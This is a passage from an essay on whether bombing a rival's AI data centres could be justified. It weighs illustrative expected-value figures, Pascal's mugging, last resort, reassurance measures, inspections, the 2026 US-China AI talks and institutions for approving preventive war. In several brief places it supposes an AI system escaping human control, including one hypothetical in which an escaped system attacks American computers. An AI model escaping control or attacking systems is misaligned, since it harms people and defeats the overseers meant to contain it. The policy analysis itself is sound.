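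A country that had given up building superintelligence could complain without any of these difficulties. Members of the coalition that Yudkowsky and MIRI propose would be in this position. At present, though, most of the countries that could object without hypocrisy have no way to destroy a data centre in China or the United States.

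## Could the stakes justify the harm, and are there alternatives?

A government might accept that bombing a data centre would wrong the technicians it killed, and still think the attack justified because AI threatens so many more people. Its case would rest on proportionality, the requirement that an attack should not do more harm than it is likely to prevent. In most wars this limits how much harm an attacker can justify, since it can point only to the people its enemy might kill or conquer. But if advanced AI might kill everyone, or end the independence of every other state, even a slight reduction in that risk could seem worth a terrible war.

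### An invented calculation

The numbers here are made up to show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival's AI programme will kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and that a strike would reduce that chance to 8%. The expected saving is 2% of 8 billion, or 160 million lives. This is an average over all possible outcomes. The strike would probably not change whether humanity survived, but there is a small chance that it would save everyone.

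Suppose too that the strike carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected loss is then 50 million lives, and the deaths in the bombed buildings are too few to affect the total. On these figures the strike looks clearly worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is only 1%, though, the expected saving falls to 16 million lives and the strike does more harm than good. The expected saving and the expected loss are equal when the risk of extinction is just over 3%.

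| Risk of extinction | Share of it the strike removes | Risk of nuclear war | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One fifth | 5% | 160 million | 50 million | +110 million |
| 1% | One fifth | 5% | 16 million | 50 million | −34 million |
| 10% | One twentieth | 5% | 40 million | 50 million | −10 million |
| 10% | One fifth | 20% | 160 million | 200 million | −40 million |

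A president would have no reliable figure for any of the first three columns. The practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed widely even about the chance of losing control of AI, and a system could escape control without killing anyone. One adviser could reasonably say 1% and another 10%, and neither could prove the other wrong. The decision whether to go to war would in effect depend on which adviser the president believed.

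The argument is weaker if the danger is domination. Suppose one country came to rule the world's other 7 billion people, and that this would be a tenth as bad for each of them as dying. Cutting the chance of it by two percentage points would be equivalent to saving 14 million lives, far fewer than the 50 million lost to the strike. The strike would have to cut the chance by more than seven points to be worthwhile. Plenty of people have risked their lives for their country's independence and would say a tenth is too low. But they were mostly risking their own lives, and a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that had no say in it.

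### What the calculation leaves out

A strike would probably delay a rival's programme without ending it, so the risk falls only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. If each extra year of safety work cut the 10% risk by half a percentage point, a two-year delay would save 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay would save only 40 million, fewer than would be lost because of the strike. The strike could even increase the danger if the rival moved its project into a bunker and rushed. If a strike were equally likely to lower the risk to 8% or raise it to 11%, the average risk would be 9.5%, and the expected saving would again be only 40 million lives.

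The calculation also leaves out what happens after the war. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, argues that philosophers who defend preventive war have paid too little attention to this. A population that has not yet attacked anyone will have good reason to resent being bombed, and may not believe that the attacker's aims are limited. Banta imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under the careful international rules that some of these philosophers propose, and finds that the rules would do too little to prevent the harm that followed. Nobody would try to occupy China or the United States after a strike on its data centres, but the two countries would still have to deal with later dangers from AI, and their engineers and officials would be much less willing to talk to each other.

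A deeper objection is that people have rights that a better overall outcome does not override. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs. But few philosophers think such rights hold whatever the consequences, and it is hard to defend letting humanity die out to avoid killing one guard. The usual compromise is that rights give way only when the stakes are very high and the danger is reasonably certain.

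Walzer's version of this compromise allows a country to override the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both close and exceptionally terrible. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely. He condemns the bombing that continued after that danger had passed. Extinction would be terrible enough, but a 10% risk from an unfinished system is not close in the way that defeat was for Britain in 1940. A strike on a data centre would be easier to justify in one respect, because the British bombers aimed at civilians, while the deaths of technicians would be a side effect.

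### Can a tiny chance justify a war?

If future generations count, the totals become much larger. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A strike that lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand would then save 100 million lives on average, twice the number lost in the first example. A government could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a foreign virology laboratory, or a university department whose students might one day have a dangerous idea.

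Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to torture an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is real makes the expected harm of refusing greater than the loss of your wallet. Most people conclude that this calculation is flawed, though they disagree about why.

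People who worry about AI usually reply that the risk isn't tiny, so their argument isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who coined that term in 2007, thinks catastrophe is close to certain. Even a 5% chance is too large to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the danger, but it doesn't show that a strike would help. That depends on how much the strike would change the risk, and the change could be tiny even if the risk is large. When the change is tiny, it is also hard to tell whether the strike makes things better or worse. If a strike carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, and such a war has a 1% chance of ending humanity, the strike adds a one-in-2,000 risk of extinction. That is five times the one-in-10,000 risk it was supposed to remove, so counting the trillion future people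 now strengthens the case against the strike.

Rules for preventive war can have the same problem. The political scientist Michael Doyle has proposed judging such a war by the harm it would prevent, the likelihood of that harm, the legality of each side's conduct, and traditional moral tests such as proportionality. As Banta explains, Doyle would let a high score on one standard make up for a lower score on another. With extinction at stake, the score for harm could be high enough to make up for almost any low score on the others. A government using such a scheme for AI would need to set a minimum likelihood and a minimum standard of evidence that applied however great the possible harm.

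### What else could a government try?

A strike also has to be better than the other alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Last resort requires that no option that would do less harm has a reasonable chance of success, so a government doesn't have to try hopeless options first.

Suppose that talks have a 30% chance of producing a verified agreement that would remove half of the 10% risk. They would save 120 million lives on average and kill nobody, which is slightly better than the net 110 million saved by the strike. The government might still be able to strike if the talks failed, although a later strike would probably achieve less. So a government can be wrong to order a strike even if it believes that the danger is enormous and that the strike would do more good than harm.

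### Promising not to dominate

If a rival fears domination, one alternative is to reassure it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, even though its power and intentions may both change.

Patell and Guest use a simple model in which the adversary can't tell whether America is restrained or aggressive. Suppose that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive America, and that it would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, break it once it was strong enough, and still gain 80. The adversary can work this out too, so the promise reassures it only if breaking it would damage America's reputation by at least 100.

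America can't prove its good faith by spending money either. An aggressive America would also be willing to pay, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a war until its AI is ready.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could raise the penalty for attacking an adversary by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI might take them back by force, and chips abroad would be easier for an enemy to bomb. Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. They would reassure an adversary only if they made up a large share of the American arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the US government would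 accept them today.

Some of their other suggestions are more practical. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, though it would have to draft the law carefully. For example, a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so a president could argue that it didn't cover a strike lasting a few days.

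These measures may still be useful, because an adversary doesn't need to be certain of American restraint to hold back. In the earlier example, an adversary struck when it was 65% sure of each of the three beliefs behind its fear. If milder measures lowered only one of these, its belief that the United States would misuse its advantage, to 60%, the chance that all three were true would fall from 27% to 25%, just enough to make waiting the better choice. If the adversary expected to catch up, the reassurance might not need to last for ever.

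None of this would calm a rival whose main fear was loss of control.

### Surviving second place

Another approach is to make falling behind less dangerous, so that a president has less reason to strike. Frelinger and Mueller propose a plan called AGI Rideout, which would make the AI industry more resilient and improve defences rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They base the plan on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

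Mazarr similarly wants both countries to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, be more open about their plans, and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Meanwhile the United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of the country against attack.

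Mazarr presents this as the opposite of MAIM, because peace would rest on each side's ability to retaliate, as in the Cold War, rather than on readiness to strike first.

Both strategies need time, because building defences takes years and Mazarr's plan relies on AI progress being gradual. If an intelligence explosion took a few weeks, the defences might be useless before anyone had finished them. Mazarr also admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Some parts of the plan could reduce that trust further, because hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them looks suspicious, and keeping level with a rival looks much like racing it.

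Neither strategy would slow the development of a system that might escape control. A country can prepare for a rival's new missiles, but preparation wouldn't help against a system that killed its whole population.

### Inspections and joint limits

A joint limit on how powerful AI may become is the only one of these alternatives that deals directly with both fears. It needs a way to catch cheats and a reason for both governments to want it.

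Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about catching cheats. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked for weapons with these traits. This seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe's view that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. But inspectors may not have to know what a system is for if the agreement limits the size of the training run. A size limit would work well until better algorithms allowed a dangerous system to be trained within it, so the two countries would have to keep lowering the limit.

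Inspectors would also have to rule out secret projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that showing that a known system is safe would not be enough, and that showing there are no unknown ones might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Hardware built into chips to enforce limits may be several years away.

Whether governments would want a limit depends on how they see the danger. In Root's first model of the race, the economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding new superweapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes this worse. Only shared dangers make cooperation possible, so governments that don't believe in those dangers have little reason to agree to a limit.

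Katzke and Futerman argue that even a successful project could be bad for the country that built it, which is another reason to sign. Whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also have extreme power at home, and American democracy would probably not survive that. China is not a democracy, but its leaders might still object to a laboratory director having more power than the Communist Party.

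### The US–China talks of 2026

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the United States and China had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials thought the US government could learn from the talks about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. That knowledge might prevent a strike based on a false alarm, though knowing the vulnerabilities would also help someone plan a strike.

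In September the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Lim and Kok (2026) described mistrust as one of the obstacles in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. A summit in Washington then ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*.

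The White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for handling incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

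Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that both leaders want a human involved in every major military operation. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. That week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

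A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent some wars. If an AI system escaped human control in China and began attacking American computers, Beijing could explain that this was an accident. If American analysts saw a suspicious training run, Washington could ask about it before assuming the worst. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what to report, and each would need some way to check the other's answers. The promise about human involvement would not prevent a strike on an AI programme, because a strike ordered by a president would comply with it.

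The two governments have announced no limits on how powerful their AI may become and no arrangement for inspecting each other's data centres. A government that has not yet offered to open its own projects to inspection can hardly claim that inspections have failed, so a strike today would not be a last resort. That could change if a rival had refused fair, mutual inspections and its AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Even then, a government planning a strike would have to explain why a cyberattack would not be enough.

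### Who may decide?

A frightened government is bad at judging whether it is justified in going to war. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, argue that preventive war can be justified, but only within institutions that hold states accountable before and after they use force.

Before attacking, a state would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. It would agree to let an impartial body judge its actions afterwards, and would face sanctions if that body found that it had misrepresented the danger or used too much force. States that had opposed a justified attack would also face sanctions, and might have to help pay for reconstruction. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

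Powerful states might promise to pay for their mistakes and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that these states hand over assets in advance, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 agreement that ended the hostage crisis. To stop a permanent member of the UN Security Council from vetoing an unwelcome report, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, since the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

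One objection is that this process would be too slow. An intelligence explosion might be over before the Council finished its first debate, and presenting the evidence in public would warn the rival to copy its model to another site. Buchanan and Keohane accept that there is a trade-off between acting in time and being sure. They note that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it had become harder. States could save some time by agreeing years ahead on what evidence they would need and who would judge it.

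Others fear that powerful countries would control the process. Banta describes critics who object that a coalition of democracies would have special rights over everyone else, when international law is supposed to treat states as equals. China would see it that way if Washington and its allies approved an attack on Chinese data centres after China had vetoed one. Other critics think that only an institution with nearly the authority of a world government could control a superpower. Buchanan replies that powerful states have good reason to accept the rules because they need allies and credibility.

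*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) raises a different objection, that Buchanan and Keohane never show how a state could be liable to attack for aggression it hasn't yet committed. A fair procedure could approve an attack on people who had done nothing to deserve it.

Reviewing a strike on an AI programme afterwards would also be much harder than it was in Iraq, because each side would have its own experts on what the unfinished system would have done. And if opponents wrongly blocked a strike and the AI then caused human extinction, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

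Even critics see some merit in the idea. Banta reports that Shue thinks such a scheme could help break the cycle in which states attack because they fear a surprise attack. Luban likes its reliance on shared institutions, but his main objection is that these institutions do not exist. That was true when he made the objection in 2007 and is still true for AI.
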